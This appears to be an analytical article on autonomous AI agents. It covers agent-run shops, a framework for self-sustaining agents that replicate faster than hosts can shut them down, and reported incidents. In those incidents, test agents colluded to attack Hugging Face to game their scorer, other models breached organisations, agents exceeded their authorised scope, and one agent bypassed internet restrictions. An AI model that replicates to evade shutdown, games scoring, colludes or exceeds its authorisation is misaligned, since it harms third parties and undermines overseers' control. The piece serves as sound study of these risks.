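More capable models might fix much of this. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than the models that have since done well on freelance projects. Anthropic suspects that Claudius bargained poorly because it was trained to be helpful, and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says that more ruthless models made larger profits in tests. A developer could therefore probably build an agent that drives harder bargains, though its employees and customers might dislike dealing with it.

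The latest trial, a Stockholm café that an agent called Mona runs for Andon Labs, hasn't gone better. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

These losses don't prove that agents can't run businesses. Many shops and cafés with human managers fail in their first year, and nobody has given a person the same premises and budget for comparison. Even a good manager can't do much if few people nearby want coffee. The need for people to catch the agents' legal and staffing mistakes is better evidence of what the agents lack, because it would remain even with more customers.

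### What it would take for an agent to support itself

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties an AI system would need to keep itself running without a human sponsor. The shops help illustrate these properties.

| Property | What it requires | What was missing from the agent-run shops |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Doing the work with nobody watching | People corrected mistakes about staff, money and law |
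| Resource autonomy | Earning and spending enough to keep running | Sales didn't cover costs, and a sponsor held the lease |
| Persistence | Moving or making copies, so that no single party can easily shut it down | The companies that set the agents up could turn them off |
| Adaptive capability | Changing its own methods when conditions change | People supplied most of the important improvements |

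Qu and colleagues arrange these into four levels. Today's agents are mostly at the first, where a sponsor provides the accounts and computers and can shut the agent down by withdrawing them. At the second, an agent controls its own money and covers its own costs. At the third, it would also set up copies of itself elsewhere, and at the fourth, it would also rewrite its methods and software as circumstances changed.

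The condition for the second level is that, over some period,

expected revenue ≥ AI models + other tools + computers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Andon Market doesn't come close to covering its costs. Its sales were about $4,000 a month, and the AI alone cost about that much, before rent or wages. An online business would have much lower costs. In April, Qu and colleagues cited the 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that agents couldn't yet support themselves financially. The best rate has since risen enough that, on the rough figures given earlier, an agent might cover its computing costs by freelancing. Earning enough has therefore quickly become much less of an obstacle, at least for work that comes with a complete brief.

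Winning and dealing with clients may now be the harder part, since Claudius and Luna made many of their worst mistakes with people. Qu and colleagues also mention the lack of tests that count an agent's costs as well as its income, the errors that build up over long tasks, and the risk that an agent's changes to itself will break something that used to work.

An agent with plenty of money could still disappear if a cloud company closed the one machine it ran on. To survive, it would have to start new copies faster than people shut them down. Suppose a copy lasts ten days on average before somebody finds it, and each new copy costs $500 to set up. Every copy would have to earn a surplus of $50 a day to keep the number of copies steady. If hosts found each copy after one day, that surplus would have to be $500 a day. Faster detection could therefore make such a system unprofitable even if nobody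 found every copy.

Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They argue that cloud companies and governments can make these agents rarer but can't rule them out, since an agent could spread across providers and countries and hold its money in cryptocurrency. They are right that it would take only one careless or malicious developer to try building one. But an agent that needs paying customers has to be easy to find, which makes it easier to stop. It could hide more easily by turning to crime, and Qu and colleagues worry that an agent under pressure to earn would turn to fraud if fraud paid better.

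Commercial motives are mixed too. Qu and colleagues suggest that developers might want agents that don't depend on any one platform, because a suspended account can ruin a business. But a developer who wants the profit has a strong reason to keep control of the agent's wallet. Qu and colleagues expect agents whose developers take a share of the profit to appear before fully separate ones, which seems likely. A few experiments already combine a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, but most depend on a single source of income, usually issuing novelty coins.

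Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose developers choose the main goal and which don't rewrite it, so even an agent at the fourth level would be only partly independent. Having the goal fixed by the developer is less reassuring if it is as open-ended as making money, since the agent could keep gathering resources long after the developer had lost interest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An agent doesn't need customers if it can break into other people's computers. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

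METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) examined how the attack happened. OpenAI had meant to keep the test's roughly 1,200 agents apart, but they found a shared place where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be working out how the test's program scored them, and that stealing the answers mattered less.

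Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anadolu Agency reports that Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

The incidents look much less like independence when we consider that both the goals and the computers came from OpenAI. OpenAI had assigned hacking tasks, and finding out how the scorer works is an obvious way to do better on them. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, at its expense, and OpenAI could stop them. METR's finding fits this reading well, because a system with its own project would have had more use for money, or for somewhere to run after the test ended, than for the details of a scoring program.

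But the same facts show that a system doesn't have to be independent to escape its bounds. The agents got past barriers their developer had built, cooperated without permission and harmed Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test. The harm was the same whether or not they had "really" chosen their own goal. The ability to switch off a machine protects people only if someone notices in time that it needs stopping. OpenAI could switch its agents off, but that didn't help much during the attack, because the company didn't connect them with it until a week after it ended.

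Both readings seem correct because they answer different questions. The incidents are weak evidence that machines are starting to choose their own purposes, but they strongly suggest that people can set the goal without controlling what happens.

The first reading also makes the agents' goal seem a little clearer than it is. OpenAI wanted to learn how well its agents could hack. If the agents were pursuing a good score by any route they could find, their goal was close to the assigned one but not the same. Training that rewards scores could plausibly produce such a gap, which is one way a machine might eventually acquire aims its developers never intended. METR's conclusion can't settle how far this had gone, because investigators have to infer a motive from what agents do and what they write, and the two may not match.

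### Tests of whether agents stay within bounds

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused an action, even when there was no other way to complete the task and OpenAI had made the reviewer easy to evade.

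These are large improvements, though even after 100 clean runs the true rate could be almost 3%. OpenAI also designed the test around an incident it already understood, and a model could learn to avoid that kind of mistake but still make a different one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, got a less favourable result. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they rely on, such as a software supplier. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The Institute has also counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or about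 one for every six runs.

The two tests rank Sol and Astra in opposite orders, and skill may explain part of the difference. The Institute's percentages count only completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the Institute would have recorded about 6% and 29%. A more capable model can therefore be more dangerous without being more inclined to break the rules. The two tests also used different situations, and the Institute tested an early version of Astra, so both results can be correct.

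Developers may also find such behaviour harder to anticipate. They watch for it partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, though Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning needed for complex tasks. The company attributes the difference partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

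On 20 September, within weeks of Astra's release, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Although the earlier model had a perfect score on its test, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the new model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

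OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back, since few firms would buy an agent that might attack one of their suppliers. That commercial pressure applies to products, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test with no customers.
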